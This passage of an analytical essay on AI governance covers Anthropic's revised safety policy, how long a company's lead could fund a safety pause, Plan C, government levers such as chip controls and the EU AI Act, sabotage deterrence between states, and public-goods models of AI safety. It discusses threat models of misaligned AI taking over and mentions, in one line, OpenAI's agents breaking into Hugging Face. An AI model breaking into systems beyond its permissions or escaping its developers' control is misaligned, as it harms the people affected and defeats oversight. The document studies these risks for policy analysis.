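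Karnofsky also worried about the old promise's effect on Anthropic's staff. If the company concluded that a model had crossed a threshold, it might have to stop work, so staff were under pressure to conclude that the model hadn't. Karnofsky felt this pressure himself, though he doesn't think it led to any unreasonable judgements. This matters to analysts because a promise to act on a warning sign gives a company a reason to overlook the sign, which affects the evidence that everyone else relies on.

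He also argues that the old policy motivated Anthropic when its goals were difficult but achievable. It pushed the company to build strong defences against people trying to get dangerous biological information from its models. Many teams had to cooperate, and he doubts they would have done so without a public goal. But the requirements for later models were so demanding and vague that they produced little useful work. He is an insider describing a change he had argued for, though his account fits the company's progress since then on more specific goals.

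### From a commitment to a recommendation

Critics object that Anthropic has turned a promise into advice. thezvi reports that Nathan Calvin lists version 3.0 among the company's failings because it drops the commitment to slow down or stop when Anthropic can't provide enough assurance about the risk.

But the old commitment had an exception, which grew over time, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the Centre for the Governance of AI. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, it would also press the US government to regulate. All of Anthropic's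 commitments were therefore conditional in principle, although many people thought they were binding, and the company did not correct them.

Williams and Freund identify a less obvious change, which is in the starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals were careless. It now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if its rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. The effect of this depends on how much Anthropic knows about its rivals:

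| What Anthropic knows | Before version 3.0 | Since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A close rival has weak safeguards | It could lower its own | It need not delay |
| It can't tell how close or careful its rivals are | It had to have strong safeguards or stop | It need not delay |
| All its rivals have strong safeguards | It had to have strong safeguards or stop | It must match them, delaying if necessary |
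| No rival is close | It had to have strong safeguards or stop | It must have a strong safety argument, delaying while it has a significant lead |

The largest difference is in the second row. Anthropic expects to be in that position often, so the starting point may matter more than the detailed promises.

Williams and Freund think that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the promise would have damaged its reputation and perhaps led regulators to step in. Such a promise increases what a company can change alone, because going ahead would do the company more harm and it will therefore give up more to stop. An actual pause would also have been a credible sign that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, much like the costly emissions cuts in Brandt and Nannerup's model. But those cuts worked as a signal because the countries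 were about to negotiate. Karnofsky expects that people would dismiss a pause as alarmism in the current political climate.

Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but came to a more favourable view of the change. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they would rather a company be honest about its constraints than maintain a promise it won't keep. They also value the Risk Reports, particularly because these cover models that Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. They think whether the change does good overall depends on how Anthropic carries it out and whether other companies use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

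They also point out that Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for anyone, such as minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals, or a requirement that its board approve the release of models above a certain level of capability. These suggestions are a useful check on the company's sorting because they are easy steps that it left off its own list. And if the problem is collective action, they argue, then by its own reasoning Anthropic must push harder for regulation than it has.

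### Changes since February 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July. In version 3.1, it clarified that it can pause even when the policy doesn't require it. By version 3.4, it had added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases that the appendix doesn't cover. Version 3.2 gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report. Previously, the company had required such a review only for a highly capable model whose public report left out important information.

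The most important revisions concern what counts as highly capable, because the promises to delay depend on it. Under version 3.4, Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. Doubling means fitting two years of ordinary progress into one. If developers normally multiply their effective computing power by 9 in a year, they would have to multiply it by about 81.

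The second test excludes cases where AI does much of the research but overall progress stays steady because other sources of progress are slowing down. Anthropic reasons that the steady trend might continue. That makes sense if the worry is a sudden acceleration. In EleutherAI's model, though, the speed of progress cancels out, and the risk comes from the growing share of work that AI systems do. That share could become large at a company without the company crossing this threshold. The company might still cross the sabotage threshold, but that requires only a risk report, with no promise to delay.

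The older versions had a lower threshold, which a model crossed if it could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company then had to explain how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that it was becoming harder to be confident of that. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold. Anthropic had already promised reports on the risk of sabotage for its most capable models, and it still publishes similar analysis, so the loss in transparency may be small. But the timing shows why outsiders want a say in where a company sets its thresholds.

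### The arithmetic of spending a lead

How much a company gains from the promise to delay while it is ahead depends on how long its lead lasts. If a company three months ahead of its nearest rival stops completely, the rival catches up in three months. If the company continues at half speed, the rival gains half a month on it every month and catches up in six.

More generally, let $L$ be the lead in months, $c$ the months of progress that the rival copies or steals at the start, $v$ the rival's speed and $s$ the leader's speed, with the normal pace equal to 1. The rival catches up after

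$$T = \frac{L-c}{v-s}$$

months, provided that $v$ is greater than $s$. Otherwise, the lead never runs out.

| What the rival does | Leader stops | Leader goes at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 3 months | 6 months |
| Speeds up by a quarter | 2.4 months | 4 months |
| Steals methods worth two months | 1 month | 2 months |
| Steals the methods and speeds up | 0.8 months | 1.3 months |
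| Slows to half speed | 6 months | The lead never runs out |

If the rival carries on as before, a three-month stop and six months at half speed each free three months' worth of the company's work for safety. An experiment that takes four months would fit into the slowdown but not the stop. But a company that only slows down keeps building more capable systems, so it should stop if its next system might be the dangerous one.

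Theft reduces a lead directly, so a company that plans to use its lead must first protect it. However, a rival that depends on continual copying has less to copy when the leader slows down. Suppose 60% of the rival's normal speed comes from its own work and 40% comes from copying the leader's new results. If the leader stops, the rival falls to 60% of its normal speed and takes five months to catch up. If the leader goes at half speed, the rival takes ten months. A rival that relied entirely on copying would never catch up, so the leader could slow down without using up any of its lead.

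A company can't measure its lead exactly, and planning around the average can be a mistake. Suppose the lead is equally likely to be one month or five, for an average of three. A safety project that needs a three-month stop has only a 50% chance of finishing before the rival catches up. The company might do better to run the most valuable one-month project first.

A three-month lead is also much shorter than the time some researchers want. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, describe a scenario by his team in which the US and China agree to slow down and spend a decade, forty times as long, working cautiously to solve alignment.

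### Plan C

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes several strategies that require different amounts of political will. In Plan C, governments do little, and a leading AI company uses a lead of two to nine months to work on misalignment. A 2026 roadmap, labelled a very rough draft, describes Plan C in more detail.

The roadmap assumes that the company is responsible and that its leaders will make very large sacrifices to reduce the risk of takeover, such as slowing down for several months. But they also lean towards going ahead and will take large risks to stay in the lead. The roadmap assumes a lead of one to twelve months over the nearest rival, which may be American or foreign. An analyst using the plan should therefore first check whether such a company exists and is in the lead. A funder can't make this true by giving the plan to whichever company is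 ahead.

By default, the company would save its lead until its AI systems were capable enough to take over both AI research and the safety work that goes with it, if people could trust them to do so. It would then stop making them more capable and use most of its lead to make them trustworthy. If that succeeded, it would hand over the management of further AI development to them, with the rest of its lead in reserve so that they could also proceed carefully. If the company kept a third of its lead in reserve and a rival carried on as before, a twelve-month lead would let it stop for eight months, and a one-month lead for less than three weeks.

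Waiting makes the pause more productive. If AI systems double the speed of safety research, a three-month pause produces six months' worth of research, and if they speed it up tenfold, it produces thirty. Researchers can also study systems closer to the ones they are worried about. But the company has to work with increasingly dangerous systems while it waits. Suppose, for illustration, that an early pause would leave the total risk of takeover at 30%, and that a later one would leave it at 20% for a company that reached it safely. Waiting is then the better choice only if the chance of a takeover before the later pause is below 12.5%.

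The roadmap gives three main reasons to slow down earlier:

- The company may be unable to keep its systems in check until the planned stopping point.
- Its lead may be so long that it can pause early and still have time for another pause later.
- Its security may be so poor that its rival advances mainly by using leaked models and methods. In that case, as in the copying example, slowing down costs little.

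A company may also have reason to continue past the stopping point. It might have methods it trusts to keep even more capable systems safe, or it might be so short of time that it has no better option. The second reason is dangerous in practice, because a company that wants to continue can easily persuade itself that it has no better option.

After the handover, the AI systems would still have to deal with competitors building unsafe AI. They could share a method for alignment, but competitors in a hurry would use it only if the safety tax was low. They could also try to stay ahead of competitors, sabotage them, or get governments to restrict them. The roadmap considers using AI before the handover to gain time, for example by demonstrating the dangers to governments. A company can therefore use its lead without help, but it may need other actors to make the result last.

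The company could also stop improving its systems, continue its safety work, let itself be overtaken, and offer its safety methods to the new leader. The authors think a chief executive is very unlikely to allow this, though they find it plausible that people will later see it as the right choice. The obvious objection is that the new leader might not use the methods. The authors consider this plausible but warn that it is also a convenient belief for a company that wants to stay ahead.

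The authors say that even if a company follows the roadmap, the most likely outcome is arguably a takeover by misaligned AI. They also expect real companies to behave much less sensibly than the plan requires. These are the judgements of people who take the risk very seriously, and no experiment or formal model supports them. The plan may still be worth following, because a company with a short lead has to compare it with its other options. But someone who shares the authors' view should also try to get more time than one company can provide.

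Plan C would also require more of Anthropic than its policy does. The policy's appendix doesn't require Anthropic to delay if any close competitor's safeguards are weak or unknown. If Anthropic has a lead, it must use up that lead by delaying only when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model. A lead of one or two months might not meet that standard, but Plan C would require Anthropic to use up even a lead that short.

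### What companies have given up in practice

Companies have already slowed parts of their work, as OpenAI did after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin's criticisms by listing decisions that had hurt his company, including delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic has given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead at many points.

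A partial pause uses up less of a company's lead than a full pause of the same length. If a company stops a third of its frontier work for six weeks, and that work matters as much as the rest, it loses about two weeks of progress. A company with a three-month lead could do this several times. The OpenAI and Mythos cases therefore support the claim that short or partial delays are feasible for a leading company. They are much weaker evidence that a company would stop everything until a rival caught up.

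The reasons for the delays matter too. OpenAI acted after a public and embarrassing failure, whereas Plan C requires a company to stop while its systems still appear to be working well and customers want more of them. thezvi accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list were expensive but thinks Anthropic had to make several of them for other reasons. A choice that a company had to make anyway is weak evidence of what it would give up voluntarily.

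The total effect of any of these delays depends on how much of its lead the company lost, what it learned in the meantime, and whether its rivals sped up, slowed down or didn't react. An analyst can't determine any of this just from the company's announcement of a pause.

Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (November 2026), an AI-written summary on a Swedish news site, cited the Financial Times as reporting that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy ahead of its stock-market listing. Without more detail, this shouldn't count as another pause, because most of the policy requires the company to report on risks or add protections, and only the promises in the appendix require it to delay.

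There is better evidence about how rivals respond to less demanding precautions. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, both OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones, and Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have done so. Some companies have also introduced filters like Anthropic's against biological-weapons requests. California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on such policies in their rules for AI companies. Other influences also contributed to all of these changes, so Anthropic wasn't solely responsible for them, but its rivals clearly didn't use its caution as a reason to do nothing.

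Amodei thinks competition for staff helps spread good practice. When new recruits say they chose Anthropic because of something responsible it does, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in doing the same. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues more generally that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it.

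His account of recruitment is an anecdote from an interested party, but the mechanism is plausible for practices that are a small burden compared with losing good staff. A pause is different, because a rival can gain more by ignoring it than by copying it. thezvi objects that when Anthropic competes at the frontier to make its good practices influential, it also gives its rivals a reason to go faster. If a rival adopts one of Anthropic's filters but speeds up by a quarter, Anthropic has made that rival's models harder to misuse but has also shortened its own three-month stop to 2.4 months.

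## What one government can change alone

When Anthropic adopts a filter or slows down, its rivals can choose whether to follow. A government can make every developer on its territory do the same at once. In the earlier example of three developers moving at speeds of 10, 9 and 8, the fastest alone could slow the frontier by only a tenth. Suppose the two fastest are in the same country and their government makes both drop to 5. That government now decides how hard the two race each other, but the third developer is abroad and can keep going at 8, so the frontier slows by a fifth.

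A government has several levers, and they act on different quantities.

| Lever | What it changes | How far | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing and audit law | The pace and care of all developers at home | Up to a complete stop | Developers abroad, relocation, weak inspection |
| Access to a large market | How companies test and release what they sell there | Up to what the market is worth to them | Companies leaving, retaliation by their home government |
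| Export controls on chips | A rival country's computing power | Probably months of delay | Smuggling, rented chips, home-made chips, better algorithms |
| Security requirements | How much of the lead a rival can steal | Can preserve a lead but not extend it | Insiders, published weights, copying from a model's answers |
| Public funding of safety research | The safety tax, for everyone who uses the results | Little in a year, perhaps a lot in ten | Methods that fail on newer systems |

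### Laws for developers at home

A licensing law requires developers to get permission before training or releasing a powerful model. An audit law lets outsiders check what developers are doing, so it reduces risk only if someone acts on what the auditors find.

The two-developer example shows how much more a government can do than a company. Developers A and B start with takeover risks of 10% and 20%. Adding a foreign developer with an independent risk of 20% brings the total to about 42%. If the government makes A and B each halve their risk, the total falls to about 32%. The foreign developer would have to raise its own risk from 20% to about 33% to cancel that improvement. When A alone halved its risk, B could cancel the improvement by going from 20% to just over 24%. The government's reduction is therefore harder to undo, though a determined foreign rival could still do it.

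American states also legislate on frontier AI, as New York did with its RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315. A state can regulate companies that do business there, but it doesn't control the country's exports, and Congress can override its laws.

### What the EU can demand of foreign companies

Most leading AI companies are American, so the European Union can influence them mainly because they want to sell in Europe. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine their makers (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The makers of the most advanced general-purpose models must address several large-scale risks, including loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is €15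 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

For a company with annual sales of €50 billion, the fine would be €1.5 billion. If a fifth of its sales are in Europe, losing the market would cost it €10 billion a year. These sales figures are illustrative, but they show why the power to restrict access matters more than the fine. That power is limited, because the company would probably accept expensive testing to stay in Europe but not a worldwide halt that cost it more than €10 billion a year.

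Market access gives the EU the least influence over systems a company doesn't sell. In EleutherAI's risk model, the danger builds up in the AI labour that companies use to develop their next systems. A company could keep a system for its own research in California for months without needing any European customers.

The Commission quickly began using its powers, sending its first formal requests for information in late August, some of them about security and outside evaluation (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). By November, it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, what they had changed afterwards, and whether new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

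The EU has few people to check what AI companies tell it. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). An open letter summarised by Uuk objects that the most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves, and calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including those about computing power.

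The companies' home government can also retaliate. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that when the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". An analyst who counts market access as a source of EU influence therefore has to account for the cost of a trade dispute and the chance that the EU backs down.

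### Chip controls

Export controls act on the pace of developers in a rival country, which domestic law can't reach. The United States has tightened its controls on advanced chips in steps since October 2022. Before the latest change, exporters needed licences to send these chips to about 40 countries, and to Chinese-owned companies anywhere, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

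Chinese companies could still rent chips in other countries' data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule, in effect since 19 November 2026, that restricts this. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies more computing power than a set threshold. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that share workloads count as one, which makes it harder to assemble a large training run from many small sites. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts giving Chinese-owned companies this much computing power, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced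 Computing* (2026).

How much this slows China depends on how progress varies with computing power. Under the square-root assumption used earlier, halving the computing power for research slows progress by 29%. Nobody has tested that assumption or measured how much computing power the controls have taken away.

Enforcement is a further weakness. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), the Commerce Department confirmed in May 2026 that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed a licence to buy Nvidia's best chips, but officials disagree about whether they could buy them without one during the previous 18 months. Officials will also review applications under the new rule case by case, so they could relax the controls without changing the text. The longer the controls last, the more reason China has to make its own chips, so the controls probably gain more time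 in their first few years than later.

### Security and public research

A government can require AI companies to guard their model weights, and it can warn them about foreign hackers and help them vet staff. A thief who takes the weights of a country's best model gets the results of years of work at once.

Weight security doesn't prevent distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, because distillation requires only enough access to ask questions. In September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A government could make companies check their customers and block suspicious accounts, though they would lose some sales, but the only sure protection is not to offer the model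 to outsiders.

The US has meanwhile given up one legal tool, an export control on the weights of advanced models, which the November rule removed, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. Its removal makes little immediate difference to theft, because the control covered exports and belonged to a set of rules that the government had never enforced.

Public money for safety research is the one lever in the table that works better if the results leak. If a government pays for a detector for deception that works on any company's systems, it benefits when foreign developers copy the detector. But this takes time, because new researchers need years of training. Governments also need to be careful about what they publish, since some research that makes AI systems easier to control also makes them more useful, and could speed up the rival.

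### How long the United States could slow down alone

If the US government stopped all its frontier developers, Chinese developers would eventually catch up. The best available measurements of how long that would take differ, even for the same model.

In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, used nine benchmarks, including two that developers could not have trained on, and put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the same model and another Chinese one, GLM-5.2, matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025, the institute had estimated the gap at six to ten months. A think-tank report summarised in Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026) put the gap at three to twelve months.

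The trend is also disputed. CAISI says the gap is widening, while an index by the company Artificial Analysis shows it roughly constant, as The Decoder notes in *China is falling behind in the AI race*. CAISI is part of a government competing with China, so independent figures would be useful. But DeepSeek also has an interest in looking good, and CAISI found its model weaker than the company's own report suggested.

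In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in a test of website coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated this as the end of America's lead. A joint British and American evaluation then found K3 far behind on offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI warns that its estimate of K3's hacking ability comes from one benchmark of 41 tasks. A model that solves half of 41 independent tasks could have a true success rate from about 35% to 65%. On the Artificial Analysis ranking, K3 was third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months.

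Four to eight months is a reasonable central range. For each end of that range, the table shows how long a complete American stop could last before Chinese developers caught up.

| What happens in China | Gap of 4 months | Gap of 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Developers carry on as before | 4 months | 8 months |
| Chip controls halve their research computing power | 6 months | 11 months |
| They steal methods worth 3 months | 1 month | 5 months |
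| They steal the weights of the best American model | Almost none | Almost none |

At half speed, the times in the first row double. The second row uses the square-root assumption and generously supposes that the controls take effect at once. In the last row, the thief would still need enough chips to run the stolen model and improve on it, so chip controls keep some value even after a theft.

These gaps are between models that the public can use. American companies may have much better models internally, and Chinese companies may too. The gap that matters most for takeover risk is in the ability to automate AI research, and rankings of chatbots or website builders are weak evidence about that. Distillation could make the true gap longer than it looks, since a rival that copies the leader slows down when the leader does.

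A government also can't pass a law and enforce it within four months. The EU's duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. A country that wants the option of using its lead to stop development needs the legal powers and inspectors in place before it decides to stop.

A short lead also makes politicians less willing to slow AI development. After Kimi K3 came out, the White House adviser David Sacks argued that the US could not risk slowing development with excessive regulation, NDTV reports.

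### Deterrence by sabotage

A country that slows down could threaten to sabotage any rival that tries to use the time to get ahead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that such threats already shape relations between the AI powers. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Hendrycks and colleagues start with a state that sees a rival trying to build AI vastly better than people at nearly everything. The rival could lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Either way, the state has reason to stop the project, and they think it could do so fairly easily. It could begin with spying, then secretly corrupt training runs or make chips fail more often. If that failed, it could openly attack data centres or their power plants with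 cyberweapons and, as a last resort, missiles. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and still leave it open to hackers and disloyal staff. A state that understands all this should expect any attempt to build such AI to fail, so it doesn't try.

Hendrycks and colleagues think Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is more realistic than a voluntary halt, because armies want the abilities that would trigger the halt, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They also say MAIM needs no lengthy treaty negotiations.

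A state can build the means of sabotage without anyone's permission, so that part is a lever. Whether the threat slows the rival depends on what the rival believes. Suppose a successful bid is worth $G$ to the rival, a sabotaged one costs it $S$, and it expects sabotage to work with probability $p$. The bid is worth making if

$$(1-p)\,G > p\,S, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < \frac{G}{G+S}$$

If $G$ is 10 and $S$ is 5, the threat deters the rival only if the rival thinks sabotage is more than 67% likely to work. Suppose the rival also believes that an undisturbed project has a 30% chance of escaping its control, with a loss of 20 if it does. The project is then worth only $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 20 = 1$ to the rival, and a 17% chance of successful sabotage is enough to deter it. These payoffs are invented, but they suggest that persuading a rival of the danger could help deter it as much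 as building better cyberweapons would.

The rival can also respond in ways that leave the world worse off, such as hiding its project, spreading it over many sites, hurrying to finish before an attack, or striking back. Most of the measures that Hendrycks and colleagues propose to keep the standoff stable need the rival's cooperation. Both sides would have to make clear which actions they would respond to and how, agree not to fortify their data centres, and accept some inspection. MAIM is therefore closer to something that depends on coordination than to something one government can change alone, even though it can begin without a signed agreement.

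In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that the standoff is stable only while states can see into each other's projects and reach them. (This is Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, not the Barnett who co-wrote the Mechanize essay.) States can probably do both today, because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips. But if the computing power needed for dangerous AI keeps falling, as Kembery expects, a project might become too small to find.

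Security also has to be strong enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to spy on and sabotage them. A government that followed the usual advice on protecting weights might weaken the deterrent by making its own project harder to sabotage. Barnett and Scher rate the danger of war under this arrangement as high and the danger of losing control of AI as medium. They favour an international halt, which they rate low on both dangers, though they admit it would be hard to achieve.

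Another problem with secret sabotage is that it can delay a rival's project but not deter the next one. Training runs often go wrong anyway, which Hendrycks and colleagues see as an advantage because it gives the attacker cover. But a rival that blames a failed run on a software bug learns nothing about the threat and will try again. To deter the rival, the attacker has to let it know what happened, which brings back the risk of retaliation.

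### When a lead becomes permanent

Whether a country should slow down alone also depends on what it would lose by being overtaken. If the rival's lead fades within a few years, the loss is temporary. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND study, models when a lead fades and when it keeps growing.

The model has a leader and a follower and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. When hardware is plentiful and investment adjusts quickly, the gaps close if

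$$\lambda_x + \lambda_z < 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lambda_x\lambda_z > \beta\rho$$

Here $\lambda_x$ is the rate at which a gap in quality grows or shrinks by itself. It is negative if the follower can copy the leader, and positive if better AI speeds up its own improvement. $\lambda_z$ is the same rate for a gap in use. $\beta$ measures how much the leader learns from using its AI more widely, and $\rho$ measures how much an improvement in AI quality increases use.

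In one of Sytsma's examples, both gaps shrink at a rate of 0.25 and the feedbacks are weak, at 0.05 and 0.1. The product of the shrinking rates, 0.0625, exceeds the product of the feedbacks, 0.005, so the lead fades. In another, both gaps shrink at 0.2, but the feedbacks are 0.9 each. The product of the shrinking rates is now 0.04, below the feedbacks' product of 0.81, so the lead grows even though AI isn't improving itself.

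Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The table gives the results for the shortest and longest head starts, and its ranges cover both fast and slow investment.

| Leader's head start | Lead eventually fades | Leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% of runs | 39–46% of runs |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 58–62% |

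These percentages depend largely on the choice of ranges and are not forecasts. Sytsma drew $\lambda_x$ evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so he assumed that AI speeds up its own improvement in more than 60% of the runs. He drew $\beta$ and $\rho$ from 0 to 1, and about 65% of such draws would break the second condition even with the fastest shrinking rates in his ranges. Someone who thinks these feedbacks are usually weak would choose ranges in which the lead fades far more often.

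Across the rows, an eightfold difference in the head start barely changes how often the lead fades. In this model, most of the danger comes from being behind by any amount when the feedbacks are strong. A country therefore has a reason to stop slowing down when its rival draws level. By then it has given up its own chance of dominance, and slowing further would give that chance to the rival.

A government that lets itself fall behind may be unable to catch up later, even by restricting the leader's chips. Sytsma tested what happens if the follower waits until the leader's income is five times its own and then restricts the leader's chips and hardware. The strongest version of this policy prevented the hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases where AI was not speeding up its own improvement, but in only 12% of the cases where it was.

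The model leaves out loss of control, so it can estimate some of the harm from slowing down but none of the benefit. A government has to weigh the two itself. If it considers permanent domination by the rival to be 30% as bad as an AI takeover, a slowdown that cuts the chance of takeover by 5 percentage points is worth it only if it raises the chance of domination by less than about 17 points. The 5 points must be the total effect, because if the rival takes the lead and is less careful, the chance of takeover may not fall at all.

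### Countries without frontier developers

Most governments have no frontier developer to license and no lead in AI development to give up. What they can change depends on what developers need from them.

A government with a large market can require testing, as the EU does, but a small country usually can't do so alone because companies can leave. A company that makes 1% of its €50 billion in annual sales there would lose €500 million a year by leaving, and it may prefer that to changing how it builds its models for everyone.

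Some countries play a role in AI development that is harder to replace. Taiwan is central to making AI chips. Malaysia hosts data centres that foreign companies use, and its trade minister said in November that they would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. A host government can see activity that the chips' country of origin can't, although a company that objects can move to a country that doesn't require disclosure.

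Any country with enough skilled staff can test models that others have released. Anyone can download the weights of Chinese open models, so a public institute can examine them without the developer's permission. British and American evaluators found that Kimi K3 helped with hacking without refusing, which gave every government reason to expect such attacks. No government can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so it can only fix the weaknesses in its own networks before attackers find them.

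These measures do little to change how likely a developer elsewhere is to lose control of its AI. To change that, a country without frontier developers has to influence the countries that have them. Canada was able to propose an international Technology Stability Board for AI on its own, but the board could do little about takeover risk unless the United States and China took part.

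## What changes only when several actors move together

Canada could propose its board without anyone's permission, but a limit on frontier AI needs several countries. How many it needs, and which ones, depends on how different actors' efforts combine.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) suggests that protection from AI's worst harms may be what economists call a public good, something everyone can benefit from without leaving less for others. A company bears the full cost of its own precautions but receives only part of the benefit, so it may do too little and rely on what others do.

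### Three ways efforts combine

The economist Scott Barrett sorted global public goods by whose effort counts in his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007), which Jonathan Anomaly (2009) summarises in a review. Polio disappears only when every country has eliminated it, so the weakest effort decides. One country that can deflect an asteroid protects all the others, so there the best effort decides. Cuts in greenhouse gases add up. If $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the efforts of $n$ actors, the amount of the good, $X$, is one of

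$$X = \min(x_1,\ldots,x_n), \qquad X = \max(x_1,\ldots,x_n), \qquad X = x_1 + \cdots + x_n$$

Keeping dangerous AI systems contained is close to the first case. Suppose three careful developers each have a 1% chance of causing a takeover, a careless one has a 20% chance, and the risks are independent. The total risk is about 22%. If the three careful developers eliminate their own risk, the total falls only to 20%. If the careless one becomes as careful as the others, the total falls to about 4%. A careful developer can therefore lower the total only slightly, however much it spends on its own systems.

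The fastest developer sets the pace of the frontier, so slowing it takes restraint from every developer near the front. Barrett puts goods that depend on such restraint in a separate group, "mutual restraint", which includes bans on nuclear testing. AI Impacts (2016) applied his scheme to AI and concluded that governments would need mutual restraint to avoid a race. It grouped the technical problem of making advanced AI safe with asteroid defence, because one successful effort could be enough.

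A funder can therefore do a lot to raise the chance of discovering an alignment method, since only one team has to succeed. If existing teams have a 50% chance of finding one, and a new team has an independent 20% chance, the total rises to 60%. But the discovery lowers takeover risk only where developers use it. If three of the four developers above adopt the method and the careless one doesn't, the 20% risk from that developer remains, however safe the others are.

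Total safety research is mostly the sum of what each actor does, so a company that does a tenth of the world's safety research and doubles its safety budget raises the total by about a tenth. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if development goes twice as fast, researchers can use AI systems at each level of capability for only half as long before better ones replace them. It gives this as a reason to doubt that a racing country can make up for its speed with more safety work. A developer that raises its safety effort by half but also halves the time available gets only three quarters as much research done at each level.

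| Quantity | Whose effort decides | What one actor can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Containment of dangerous systems | The least careful developer | Little, unless it is that developer or has authority over it |
| Pace of the frontier | The fastest developer | Little, unless it is far ahead of the rest |
| Discovery of an alignment method | The most successful team | A lot, if it has money and skilled researchers |
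| Use of that method | The last developer to adopt it | Make the method cheap and easy to copy |
| Total safety research | Everyone, in proportion to their work | Add its own share |

An actor with a large enough stake may pay for a public good whatever the others do. Blomquist and colleagues call such actors a "privileged group", following the economist Mancur Olson. Suppose a research programme costs $10 billion and lowers the world's expected losses by $60 billion. A country that would bear a quarter of those losses gains $15 billion and should pay for the programme alone, but one that would bear 1% gains $0.6 billion and will probably wait for somebody else.

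Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that people would free-ride most when the best single effort determines the outcome for everyone, and least when the weakest effort does. Their experiments strongly confirmed this. So a funder can't assume that someone will search for an alignment method just because many people could. The weakest-link result is more encouraging, but an AI developer may win a fortune by being less careful than its rivals, which is a stronger temptation than saving the cost of a contribution.

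### Racing to the precipice

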